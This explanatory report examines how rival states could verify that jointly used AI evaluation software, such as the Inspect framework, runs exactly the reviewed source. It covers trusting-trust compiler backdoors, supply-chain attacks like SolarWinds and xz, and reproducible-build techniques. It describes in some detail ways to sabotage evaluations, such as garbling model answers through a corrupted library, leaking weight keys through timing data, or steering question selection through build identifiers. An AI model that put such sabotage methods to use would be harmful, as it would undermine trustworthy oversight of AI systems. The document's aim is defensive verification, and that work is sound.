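# Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling for jointly used AI evaluation software

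## What two rival states need to confirm about evaluation software

People write computer programs as text, called source code. Another program translates this text into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling are two methods for checking that a binary came from a given source and contains nothing else. Programmers and security researchers developed them for ordinary software, where the worry is that someone might tamper with a program on its way from author to user.

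The same worry arises in AI governance if two rival states agree to test each other's AI models with shared software. Both can read the source code before they sign, but the test results come from the binary, which neither can usefully read. Each state therefore needs to confirm, without trusting the other, that the binary matches the source it reviewed.

### Where the demand comes from

Proposals for international agreements on AI often include model testing. For example, one of the hypothetical treaty rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires states to test the most advanced models for risks to international security. Such a rule is of little use if the other side has no reason to believe the results.

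Scher and Thiergart (2024) address that problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects advanced AI to kill everyone if it is built under present conditions. They suggest reading the report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. One of its three policy goals is to ensure that model evaluations are authentic. The inspecting party must know that it is testing the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the tests must measure what they are meant to measure.

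To meet the first two requirements, they propose a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. It would run only code that both states have approved. The developer would keep its model but not see the test questions, and the inspecting party would have reason to believe the result.

Scher and Thiergart rate this use of protected hardware as "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to four years to design and implement. "Medium" means that some technical innovation is missing, and that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply it in a year. They doubt that existing hardware would hold up against the most capable states, which would have physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. NVIDIA did not design the protected mode of its H100 chip to withstand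 advanced physical attack, and nobody has tested current AI chips hard enough to be confident in them. The rating is also generous, because it assumes political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates. MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 repeats the warning that present chips may not hold against well-resourced states, but it is an informal digest of a 2024 paper and so is weak evidence about the hardware of 2026.

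The phrase "mutually approved code" also omits the step between the source code that people approve and the binaries that processors run. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model's code and weights (the numbers the model learned in training). An inspector compares the hash from the evaluation with the hash from deployment. A match shows that the same code and weights ran both times, but not what they were made from. Scher and Thiergart come close to this point in a note on a different mechanism, where they say that inspectors may find it hard to be sure they are seeing "the true code being run".

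### Two states and one test program

Suppose that States A and B sign such an agreement. They first test B's newest model in a data centre on B's territory, so B is the host and A is the inspecting party, which relies on the result. They later swap roles. They choose Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, as the test program. According to the *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has three main components: a dataset of prompts with target answers or grading guidance, "solvers" that send the prompts to the model and may give it tools, and "scorers" that grade the model's output.

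Inspect is a realistic choice. Its MIT licence would let A and B copy, change and redistribute it without anyone's permission. Evaluators in China and the US, the main rivals in AI, already use it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, used Inspect for its agentic tests, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The hardware was also similar. The Shanghai team ran most of its open models on eight NVIDIA A100 chips, and CAISI used NVIDIA's H200 and B200. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a joint exercise in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model with both Inspect and a second platform, Moonshot. But those governments were cooperating to make their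 tools work together, which is much easier than detecting cheating.

The name "Inspect" also doesn't identify one fixed set of software. The package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) gives its status as beta and its release date as 26 September 2026. It was the tenth release that month. It directly requires 41 other packages, setting a minimum version for 31 of them and no version for the other ten, so two states that install the same release of Inspect a month apart can end up with different software. The developers keep a lockfile, which is a list of exact package versions. A and B would have to agree on such a list, down to the individual files, and agree again for each update.

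### From source code to binary

Suppose one of the programs in the test keeps a tally of dangerous answers. In the programming language C, the line that adds one to the tally might be `count = count + 1;`. For an ordinary Intel or AMD processor, a program called a compiler can translate this into three bytes, which programmers write as `83 C0 01`. Usually a linker also joins the translated pieces, libraries supply ready-made parts, and scripts run everything in the right order. Together with the compiler, these make up the toolchain. The compiler and linker are themselves binaries.

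Reviewing source code for deliberate sabotage is hard, and reviewing the binary instead is harder. Changing the middle byte, so that the line becomes `83 E8 01`, makes the program subtract one for each dangerous answer, and someone who knew where to look would spot this at once. But compilation usually strips out the programmer's comments and most of the names, and the compiler reorders and merges instructions for speed. A large machine-learning library becomes many millions of instructions with no explanation of what any of them is for. Analysts have tools that turn machine code back into something more legible, and they regularly use them to find malicious code in binaries. However, finding a known kind of malicious code is different from showing that a binary contains none, and a state that planted hidden code would hardly use anything as crude as a subtraction.

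A and B can use hashes to check that they hold identical copies of a file. A common method, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, and a change anywhere in the file gives a completely different result. Some different files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has ever found such a pair for SHA-256. A and B can therefore compare their copies of even an enormous file by reading 64 characters to each other over the telephone. They cannot check that a binary came from particular source code by comparing the hashes of the two, because source and binary are different files and neither hash can be calculated from the other. To connect source and binary, somebody has to build the binary again.

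Inspect itself largely escapes the difficulty. It is a Python program, and Python programs normally travel as source, which another program, the interpreter, carries out line by line. (The browser viewer for results is an exception, since its TypeScript code has to go through a build step.) What A and B review at this level is very nearly what runs. The interpreter, however, is a binary, and so is most of what lies beneath it. The full evaluation stack, meaning all the software that takes part in testing the model, looks roughly like this when the model runs on NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI arithmetic:

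| Layer, from the top | Its part in the test | What A and B receive |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, tools, scoring rules | Set the tasks and the grading | Text and Python source |
| Inspect | Puts questions to the model, collects and scores answers | Python source |
| Supporting Python packages | Network connections, file handling, arithmetic | Python source, with some binaries |
| Python interpreter | Carries out the Python code | Binary; source public |
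| vLLM and PyTorch | Load the weights and compute the model's answers | Python source and large binaries; source public |
| GPU maker's mathematical libraries | Fast arithmetic on the GPU | Binary; source mostly secret |
| Linux and container software | Manage memory and files, keep programs apart | Binary; source public |
| GPU driver | Passes work from Linux to the GPU | Binary; source partly public |
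| Firmware | Runs the devices themselves | Binary; source mostly secret |

Hidden code in any of these layers could invalidate the test. Even a perfect review of Inspect would not protect against a maliciously altered PyTorch, because Inspect scores whatever answers it receives from PyTorch.

### What each side fears

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts inside protected hardware. Code ran only after both parties had approved it. The paper starts from two risks: a computer's operator can look at users' data, or can secretly run a different program from the one they requested and send back false results.

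When B is the host, A's greatest fear is false results. B owns the building and the machines, and it could mislead A without faking the whole test. A version of PyTorch that slightly garbled the model's answers on a few subjects, such as virology, would make a dangerous model look mediocre. A also has its own secrets to protect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that if the questions leak, a developer can train its model to do badly on exactly those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure testing protect the model owner's secrets but neglect the evaluator's.

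B fears that the software will secretly leak information. The evaluation stack handles the weights directly, and they may be among the most valuable things B owns. A complete set can run to hundreds of gigabytes, which is too large to fit in a test report, but the software could hide a 32-byte encryption key in the last digits of a few dozen timing measurements.

If B compiles the binary, A has reason to worry about the results, and if A compiles it, B has reason to worry about its own secrets. A neutral builder has to satisfy both states, and either one might have bribed or hacked it. Using the same binary when each state tests the other does not remove these worries, because hidden code can stay inactive until it receives a signal that only its author knows.

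### Three claims inside "approved code ran"

After the test, A wants to say that the approved code ran. That statement combines three claims, and each can be false while the other two are true.

One thing the two states need to confirm is that the source code does what they agreed and contains no sabotage. Reviewers check this by reading the code, but reading can't fully establish it. If they miss a well-disguised flaw in the scoring rules, software built correctly from that source will contain the flaw too.

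The two states also need to confirm that the binary was built only from the source code the reviewers read. Someone could add an instruction during the build, corrupting the binary while leaving the source clean.

The last thing to confirm is that the matching binary is the one that runs. B might show A's inspectors a file with the correct hash and then run a different one. The usual safeguard is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded.

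Trask and colleagues report that their pilot left a gap in each of the three. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and the outside evaluators could not inspect all of it. The operating system inside the protected environment had public source code, but outsiders could not rebuild individual versions exactly because each build takes a private signing key as an input. The partners also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the hardware attestation of what was running. AVERI, the evaluation institute, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. That was reasonable among partners, but it is hard to imagine a rival state doing the same, least of all for the verification service.

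Their security argument also assumes that the operator of the computer and the maker of the chip do not collude. That assumption is fairly safe when a company rents machines from a cloud provider, but two states could not share it if the host government can give orders to both firms.

None of the three claims establishes that the tested model is the one B actually uses, or that the test questions are good. Confirming the model's identity requires comparing weights. Scher and Thiergart consider validating the questions a long scientific project, and they doubt that current tests can reliably elicit everything a model can do.

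Of the three, the match between binary and source looks the easiest to check. A could compile the reviewed source itself and compare the result with the file B intends to run. But honest builds of the same source often differ, for reasons as trivial as a timestamp that the toolchain wrote into the file. A's own compiler is also a binary that somebody else probably made, and if it is corrupt, it can add code that appears nowhere in the source A reviewed.

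## How a compiler can insert a backdoor absent from the source

A corrupted compiler can add a backdoor, which is hidden code that gives its author secret power over a program. In the worst version, the trusting-trust attack, a corrupted compiler binary inserts hidden code into chosen programs and into new copies of itself, while the source code of the programs and the compiler stays clean.

The copying separates this attack from simpler sabotage. Suppose again that B wants PyTorch to garble the model's answers about virology. B could write the garbling code into PyTorch's source, where A's reviewers might find it. If B alters the finished PyTorch binary instead, A can remove the change by recompiling PyTorch from the reviewed source. B could also corrupt the compiler so that it adds the garbling code whenever it compiles PyTorch. Recompiling PyTorch would then reinsert the backdoor, but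 A could still fix the compiler by recompiling it from clean source. In a trusting-trust attack, this fails too, because the corrupted compiler does the recompiling and copies its malicious code into the new compiler.

### From Multics to Unix

The idea comes from a US Air Force evaluation of Honeywell's Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. Paul Karger and Roger Schell played the attackers, and the Air Force published their results in 1974. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) looks back on the exercise and reprints the original report.

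They changed the binary of one Multics routine so that anyone who supplied a secret 72-bit password could read or alter the most protected part of the system. They had first put this backdoor in a different routine, but moved it when they learned that routine was due for recompilation, which would have erased it.

Karger and Schell described a backdoor that could survive regular recompilation, which had otherwise looked like a good defence. The Pentagon's contract even required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could compile Multics itself, much as A hopes to do with the evaluation software. Most of the protected core of Multics was written in a language called PL/I, and the PL/I compiler was also written in PL/I. An attacker could change the compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the core, and made the same change to itself whenever someone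 recompiled it.

They did not build this, but they thought it practical at "perhaps five times" the costs they had listed. Their whole exercise took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. Even if they meant five times the total, the work would take about 1,300 hours, less than a year for one person. They added that several hundred times their costs would be nominal to a foreign agent.

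They also showed that a backdoor could reach users through normal software distribution. They planted a harmless change in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Their report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when auditors at General Motors noticed an odd error.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the compiler idea and implemented it. He explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He could remember only that the idea came from an Air Force document, so Karger and Schell later gave him a copy.

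### Thompson's three stages

Thompson began with a program that prints its own source code. The program stores most of its text as data and prints that data twice, once as a list of character codes, which recreates the stored copy, and once as ordinary text, which recreates the instructions. It needs the stored copy because an instruction that quoted the whole program would have to contain itself. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will reproduce that too.

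Thompson's next stage showed that a compiler binary can contain information that has disappeared from its source. C programmers write `\n` for a new line. The C compiler is itself a C program, and the line of its source that handles this symbol amounts to "for `\n`, produce `\n`". This circular definition works only because the existing compiler binary already contains the number for a new line. To add a new symbol, `\v` for a vertical tab, Thompson had to write its number, 11, into the source and compile it. Once he had installed the new binary, he could replace the 11 with `\v`. The number was then gone from the source, but each new compiler binary would still get it from the binary that compiled it.

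In the last stage he combined the two tricks. He added code to the compiler that looked for a pattern from the Unix login program and, when it found one, inserted instructions to accept a password of his choosing for any user. A second addition looked for a pattern from the compiler's own source and used the self-reproducing trick to insert both additions. He compiled the modified source once, installed the resulting binary and deleted the additions from the source. From then on, the binary put them back whenever anyone used it to recompile the compiler.

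In security research, a trigger is the condition that activates hidden code, and a payload is what the code then does. A trusting-trust attack needs one trigger and payload for the target program and another pair for the compiler itself. The code inserted into the target program can also have its own trigger, such as Thompson's password. If B corrupted the compiler used for PyTorch, the compiler's trigger for PyTorch might be a distinctive line of its source, and the garbling code it inserted might do nothing until a certain phrase appeared in a test question.

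### Running the original code

Thompson's lecture gave only an outline of the program. At a conference in March 2023 he remarked that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who had worked on the Go language, then asked. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, published the code with detailed notes. It consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and Thompson had finished it by June 1975. Cox ran it on an emulated Unix system of that period, with these results:

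| Compiler used | Source code compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean compiler | Clean compiler, 10,724 bytes |
| Clean | Compiler with Thompson's additions | Corrupted compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Corrupted | Clean compiler | Corrupted compiler, 12,918 bytes |
| Corrupted | Clean login program | Login program that accepts Thompson's password |

Only one of these four steps uses source code a reviewer could object to, and the attacker can take that step in private and then delete the evidence. Someone who later reviews all the source will find nothing wrong.

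Recompiling the compiler and comparing the binaries doesn't reveal the backdoor either. When Cox used the corrupted compiler on the clean source, the new binary differed from the old one only in a file name that the compiler had stored in it. After one more round the two were identical, so a test that recompiles a compiler with itself and checks for a match would pass. If A and B both build PyTorch with the same corrupted compiler, they can get the same hash and the same backdoor. To detect it, they would have to use an unrelated compiler, which is the idea behind diverse double-compiling.

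Anyone with both files could have seen that the corrupted compiler was about a fifth larger than the clean one, but a victim normally has only the corrupted file. Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, adds that Thompson's compiler also rigged the disassembler, the tool that displays a binary's instructions, so that victims saw nothing unusual. The code Cox published lacks this feature, although an attacker could add it in the same way as the login backdoor. As a smaller precaution, Cox's code stays inactive when a programmer asks the compiler to display the source as it stands partway through compilation.

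Thompson also tried the attack on colleagues. According to Cox, he induced another group at Bell Labs to copy the corrupted compiler, and it eventually corrupted their login program. They noticed something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. They tinkered with it until the copying mechanism broke, and Thompson has said he isn't sure they ever realised what they had found. David A. Wheeler, the security researcher who developed diverse double-compiling, warns in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* against relying on future attackers to make such mistakes, since they can easily check that the compiler reproduces itself exactly.

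The attack can also work in modern compilers, which are more complex than those of the 1970s. Cox wrote a version for the Go compiler that makes a program meant to print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. This version also survived recompilation from clean source.

### Infected programming tools

Criminals and spies have certainly attacked programming tools, but the well-documented cases all fall short of a trusting-trust attack.

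In the XcodeGhost attack of 2015, counterfeit copies of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone and Mac apps, added malicious code to the apps that developers built with them. Wheeler cites an estimate by the security firm FireEye that this affected more than 4,000 apps, and the popular messaging app WeChat was among those infected. Here too, the malicious code was in the binaries but not in the developers' source code. But the counterfeit Xcode did not have to survive recompilation, because developers receive Xcode as a finished product. They could remove the infection by installing a genuine copy from Apple and rebuilding their apps.

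Operation ShadowHammer, which the security firm Kaspersky disclosed in 2019, was more selective. The attackers changed one line in the development software of at least three gaming companies. When the companies' programmers used a certain Microsoft library, the altered tools silently added a tampered library with a similar name. A review of their source code would have missed this, but the altered tools did not insert the change into new compilers.

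Some malicious programs copy themselves through programming tools. Octopus Scanner, which a researcher described in 2020, spread through projects made with NetBeans, a tool for writing software, and through the files those projects produced. It did not need to corrupt a compiler. Induc, a 2009 virus, infected a library that the programming tool Delphi adds to the programs it builds, and those programs then infected other copies of Delphi. A blog post by jpluimers (2016), *Ken Thompson*, goes too far in counting Induc as a real case of what Thompson described, because the virus left the compiler itself alone.

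The closest example to a full attack is an anecdote that Wheeler repeats. A programmer said that a former graduate student had corrupted a compiler so that it added a backdoor to the login program and corrupted itself again when recompiled. If the story is true, this was a complete trusting-trust attack, but the only evidence is the programmer's answer to an online question about coders' worst nightmares.

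The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would be very hard to notice. Such attacks may also be rare because, as Cox points out, attackers have far easier options, since almost nobody checks whether the binaries they download match the source. The intruders at the software company SolarWinds, for example, only had to tamper with its build process. But A and B plan to make this check. If this closes the easier routes, a state that still wants to cheat has more reason to attempt a compiler backdoor.

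### Is the attack too fragile to matter?

A common objection is that a corrupted compiler has to recognise programs that nobody has written yet. Thompson's code looked for exact lines of text, such as `namep = crypt(pwbuf);` in the login program. If a programmer had renamed a variable in that line, the next login binary would not have contained the backdoor. A similar change in the compiler's source could have ended the whole attack at the next recompilation.

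Several readers of Schneier's post made versions of this objection. One argued correctly that no corrupted compiler could understand every programming language people might invent. Rice's theorem implies a stronger result, that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as a compiler. But an attacker doesn't need such a general test. Schneier claims only that the attack works if programmers update the compiler's source without completely rewriting it, and most new compiler versions are updates of this kind. The attacker can also have the corrupted compiler search for text that programmers rarely change, such as the name of a function used throughout the program.

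The attack's fragility probably offers some protection to ordinary software that changes over decades. It protects A much less, because A and B have to agree on exact versions of everything to be able to compare builds. B helps to choose those versions, so it knows exactly which source code its corrupted compiler has to recognise. When the two states consider an update, B sees the new source before anyone uses it and has time to adjust the attack.

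B would still have to get its corrupted compiler to A, and a state's resources matter most at this step. A state could break into the servers that distribute a compiler, or place an agent among the people who prepare the binaries. It could also test its methods in advance, as Karger and Schell did on a separate Multics machine before using them at MIT, where a crash might have revealed the attack. It could keep copies of every likely compiler, test its hidden code on each new release and replace any version that stopped working.

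The size of modern compilers is unlikely to prevent this attack. Schneier thinks their complexity makes it easier, because there are more places to hide code. Cox was surprised by how little an attacker needs to learn to use Thompson's method. It changes the source text as the compiler reads it, so the attacker can ignore most of what the compiler does afterwards.

Money helps B much less if A makes choices that B cannot predict. B can prepare for the compiler named in the agreement and perhaps a dozen others, but would struggle to corrupt an obscure one that A has kept on an old disk and picks only after B has delivered its software.

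## Reproducible builds and what a matching hash proves

Honest builds of the same source often differ, so A learns very little if it compiles the reviewed source and the result has a different hash from B's file. Reproducible builds remove these innocent differences, so the hashes can match and a mismatch is worth investigating.

### The definition

*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) defines a build process as reproducible if the same version of the source code, built with the same versions of all its build dependencies, always produces bit-for-bit identical artifacts (the files a build outputs), "no matter the environment".

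Fixing the source means naming an exact version, which A and B could identify by a hash of the source files.

The build dependencies are everything else that legitimately shapes the result, including the compiler, linker and libraries. These need exact versions too, because a newer compiler may turn the same source into different machine instructions if its developers have found a faster way to do something. Under the definition, that difference isn't a failure.

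"No matter the environment" means that nothing else may affect the result. A and B should get the same file even if their computers have different clocks, user names, folder names and language settings. The Reproducible Builds project, a non-profit initiative that popularised the method, uses a less strict definition. Its *Definitions* requires identical results only in the same build environment, and lets the software's authors or distributors specify which features of the environment matter. According to the project's *What's in a build environment?*, these can include even the build folder and the name of the user running the build.

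Both definitions require people to hold a list of things fixed, and they differ mainly in how long that list may be. A short list is better, because a build that works only in one unusual setup is hard for others to repeat. The project's members are still debating the wording. *Collaborative Working Sessions*, Reproducible Builds' notes from a 2025 summit, includes a proposal that anything not explicitly stated as an input should make no difference, but it records no settled outcome. That proposal would suit A and B well, since they need a written list anyway.

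A bit-for-bit comparison fails if a single bit differs, but somebody has to decide which files to compare. The project leaves this choice to the distributor too, and normally excludes by-products such as build logs. If B made the choice alone, it could hide code in a file that nobody compares. The agreement should therefore cover every file that the evaluation machine loads.

### Why honest builds differ

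Lamb and Zacchiroli divide the causes of unreproducible builds into uncontrolled inputs, where the build picks up something from its surroundings, and non-determinism, where the build behaves unpredictably. A sealed environment with standard settings, such as a virtual machine, removes many uncontrolled inputs. The Bitcoin and Tor projects started this way. But a sealed environment usually can't prevent non-determinism, and it can hide assumptions, for instance when the build turns on certain optimisations based on the processor it detects. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the build so that its surroundings don't affect the output.

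Timestamps are by far the most common cause. Many tools write the current date into their output, and C programmers can insert it by writing `__DATE__` in the source. The best remedy is to leave the date out, since it doesn't identify the version, because anyone can build old software today. Where a file format requires a date, developers can use SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that build tools read instead of the clock. According to Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, it usually holds the time of the last change to the source, in seconds since the start of 1970. It works only with tools whose developers have added support for it. Setting both computers' clocks to the same time is less reliable, because long builds take varying amounts of time and a tool that runs near the end will still record a different time.

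Lamb and Zacchiroli describe most of the other causes, which are just as mundane. The project has separate guides on *Build path*, *Stable order for inputs*, *Locales* and *Randomness*.

| Cause | How it changes the binary | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Build path | The compiler records the folder that held the source, such as `/home/alice/tally` | A compiler option that substitutes a fixed name |
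| File order | Computers list the files in a folder in different orders, and the linker joins the pieces in that order | Sort the list first |
| Locale (language and region settings) | These settings affect date formats, alphabetical order and character encoding | Use one standard locale for every build |
| Parallelism | Tasks that run at the same time finish in varying order, and the output reflects that order | Sort the results before writing them |
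| Randomness | A tool writes a random identifier into the file | Start the random number generator from a fixed value |
| Unused memory | Gaps between pieces of data contain leftover bytes | Fill the gaps with zeros |
| Archive details | An archive stores its maker's user name and the dates of its files | Replace them with fixed values |

The remedies can interfere with each other. Sorting a list of files doesn't help if A's computer sorts by French rules, which ignore capital letters, and B's sorts capitals first. The compiler option that removes the folder name also contains it, and some packages save their compiler options in the finished file, so the name ends up there anyway.

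Embedded signatures are harder to deal with. A developer's digital signature shows who issued a file, and making it requires a private key that the developer must not share, so nobody else can reproduce a file that contains the signature. This was the obstacle to rebuilding the operating system in Trask and colleagues' Gemini pilot. Developers can put the signature in a separate file, but Lamb and Zacchiroli note that existing distribution systems would need extensive changes to handle the extra files.

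To repeat a build, the second party also needs to know which source and tools the first party used. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, records this in a .buildinfo file, which lists the exact source version, the version of every build dependency and the hashes of the results. The builder can sign the file to attest that they got these hashes from this source and these tools. Someone else can then install the same versions, build again and compare the hashes. Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment* describes similar records in several other projects. Without such a record, the rebuilder has to work out from the published package which tools the builder used.

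Comparing hashes can show that two files differ, but not where. The Reproducible Builds project developed diffoscope to locate the differences. It unpacks both files, including nested archives, converts their contents to readable form and displays what differs. In one example from Lamb and Zacchiroli, a generated file had the same entries in a different order in each build, which suggested that file order was the cause. An engineer still had to decide whether to fix that package or the widely used build tool that had generated the file.

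To find problems before anyone else has to rebuild the software, Debian's developers also build each package twice, with more than 30 deliberate differences between the two environments. For example, they set the second computer's clock 18 months ahead and reverse the order in which it lists files. Each state could run this kind of test on its own before the two compare results, which would prevent many false alarms.

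### A constructed example

Suppose A and B try the method on a small C program called `tally`, which counts dangerous answers. (The program, dates and hashes are invented.) They agree on the source code and on the GCC compiler's version and options, and both use ordinary Intel computers. A builds the program on 5 October 2026 and B builds it the next day. The compiled files are the same length, but A's hash begins with `7c1e` and B's with `e093`.

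They run diffoscope, which shows two differences. The text that the program prints when it starts contains `Oct 5 2026` in A's file and `Oct 6 2026` in B's. The files also have different build identifiers, which are 20-byte labels that the linker calculates from the rest of the file. The changed digit in the date is enough to change the whole label. A and B search the source for the date and find this line:

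`printf("tally 1.0, built %s\n", __DATE__);`

Before building again, each sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to 1790812800, which is midnight UTC on 1 October 2026, when the source last changed. GCC now writes 1 October into both files, the linker calculates the same identifier, and both hashes begin with `52ab`. Deleting the date from the source would have worked too.

### What the match establishes

A now knows that B's file is exactly what A's own toolchain makes from the reviewed source. B can't have added anything to its file, during the build or afterwards, unless the same addition got into A's build. A has learned this without trusting B's programmers or reading the binary.

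A has to do its own build for this to work, because B's assurance that `tally` is reproducible would be worth little to A. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from an open-source security organisation, distinguishes a reproducible build from one that somebody has independently verified.

Ordinary users rarely rebuild their software, so Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users could trust the hash reported by more than half of a community of independent builders. An attacker would then need to control at least half of the builders. Two rival states don't need such a vote, because each has the resources to build the software itself. If they did vote and disagreed, there would be no majority, and if they invited other builders, they might argue over which ones the other side controlled.

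A mismatch is less informative than a match. It means either that the build isn't reproducible or that someone has tampered with one of the builds, possibly A's. A and B should investigate before either accuses the other of cheating.

Matching hashes don't show that the compiler is trustworthy. A and B need the same compiler version to get identical files, and the easiest way to ensure this is to install the same compiler binary. If that binary contains a trusting-trust attack, their hashes will still match. The same applies to a corrupted linker or to any corrupted prebuilt library that both copy into the program. More rebuilders don't help if they all use the same corrupted tools. Lamb and Zacchiroli acknowledge that reproducible builds don't settle whether people can trust the compiler.

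The match also doesn't show that the reviewed source is safe, or that B's machine runs the matching file during the test.

### SolarWinds and xz

Two real attacks show where a rebuild helps. In the first, intruders broke into SolarWinds, whose Orion software much of the US government used to manage its networks. *SUNSPOT*, by the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped investigate, describes the malicious program that the intruders left on a build server. The program checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then put the original back when the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked the original's hash, probably to make sure that the replacement would fit, since a failed build might have led the developers to investigate.

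A reviewer who read the source before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. Checking the digital signature wouldn't have revealed the problem either. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds signed the corrupted software and sent it to customers as a normal update, so the genuine signature showed only that the file came from SolarWinds.

An independent rebuild could have exposed the attack, because a clean computer compiling the same source would have produced Orion without the backdoor, and the hashes would have differed. Customers couldn't do this because Orion's source wasn't public. SolarWinds could have, but unless it had already made the build reproducible, the backdoor would have been one of many differences between the builds. SolarWinds has since said that it builds its software in parallel in three isolated environments, and its *Setting the new standard in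 secure software development* adds that it has changed its compilation to produce deterministic results. Unlike Orion's customers, A and B would each have the source and could build it on their own machines.

A matching hash would not have exposed the xz attack of 2024. XZ Utils is a compression library that almost all Linux distributions use. Its official source packages contained malicious material that was missing from the project's public repository, where the developers keep the source and its history. The material added a backdoor that let the attacker run code on other people's computers. Anyone who rebuilt the library from the official package would have reproduced the backdoor, so even a hundred honest rebuilders could have got the same hash.

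Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025), in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, nevertheless use xz as an argument for reproducible builds. They have in mind a check before compilation, in which someone recreates the source package from the repository and compares it with the official one. This could have revealed the tampering in xz. However, source packages often include generated files that the repository lacks, so developers would have to make the creation of the source package reproducible too, or untampered packages would fail the check.

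A and B can avoid this problem by reviewing exactly the files they build from. If their reviewers read the repository while their builders use the official package, every hash can match even though nobody has read the malicious part.

### When the files almost match

People who rebuild software often get two files that differ in a few places, for reasons they think they understand. Sharma and colleagues use the term "accountable builds" for cases where someone explains and documents the differences instead of removing them. This is often reasonable among cooperating developers, because most differences are accidents and few people would refuse to use a program if the only remaining difference were a date.

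Software can do part of this work by canonicalization, which means converting both files to a standard form before comparing them, for example by deleting dates and sorting entries. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 12,283 files from Java packages that had failed to match. Google's tool OSS-Rebuild made 9.48% of them match, and the researchers' improved version made 26.89% match. They couldn't identify the causes of some of the remaining differences.

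Canonicalization can also hide a real difference by deleting too much, as Sharma and colleagues warn. Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* similarly says that tools that skip signatures must be easy to audit, because otherwise they might skip bytes that change how the program behaves. At a 2016 meeting, Reproducible Builds participants agreed on a definition that rules out special comparison tools. Under that definition, developers who want to strip something from a file should do so as part of the build, and the stripped file must still work. A and B would do well to adopt this rule, because they could then run the same file they compared.

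It is hard to tell by inspection whether a difference is harmless. A contributor to Debian's *Clarify Android/apk situation in docs/embedded-signatures/* points out that Android apps can look up who signed them and change their behavior accordingly. An evaluation program could have a similar weakness. Suppose it uses its build identifier to seed the random selection of 200 test questions from a pool that both states know. Reviewers might see nothing wrong with that, but if A accepts any build identifier as a harmless difference, B can try thousands until it finds one that selects very few virology questions.

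Accepting explained differences is therefore much riskier between rivals. Once B knows which differences A will excuse, it knows where to hide something. B could also hide one important difference among many trivial ones. The *diffoscope* reports that Sharma and colleagues collected had a median size of 102 kilobytes, but the largest was 3.4 gigabytes, far too long for anyone to read. According to its 2020 Debian manual page, *diffoscope* shortens long reports by default and has options to ignore chosen files or mask chosen text. A and B would also have to agree on these settings.

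A and B can change the build and run it again, which people checking old releases usually can't do. If B says that a timestamp caused the mismatch, they can set the timestamp to a fixed value, rebuild, and see whether the files become identical. If the files still differ, B's explanation was incomplete. A should normally accept an explanation only after this test has produced identical files.

This doesn't work for an embedded signature, because A can't make B's signature. But A can copy B's signature into its own build, check that the result is identical to B's file, and verify the signature with B's public key. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, uses a tool that copies signatures this way. Some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same file, so B would still have a little freedom to choose the signature's bytes, and the reviewers would need to check that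 the program doesn't use them for anything else. It would be simpler to keep the signature in a separate file that the evaluation program never reads.

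## What the Tor and Debian projects achieved

Developers at Tor and Debian began working on reproducible builds in 2013. The Tor Project makes a browser for people who expect governments to spy on them, so its developers had to plan for attackers much like B. Debian's developers distribute tens of thousands of programs and have published years of figures on how often untampered builds match.

### Tor Browser

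Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox that hides its users' identity and location by sending their traffic through the Tor network. In the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One* (2013), Mike Perry, one of the browser's developers, explained that he wanted identical builds because he feared attackers would break into the computers that build a popular program and put malicious code into an official, properly signed update. Such an update could reach hundreds of millions of machines at once. The SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020, worked in much this way.

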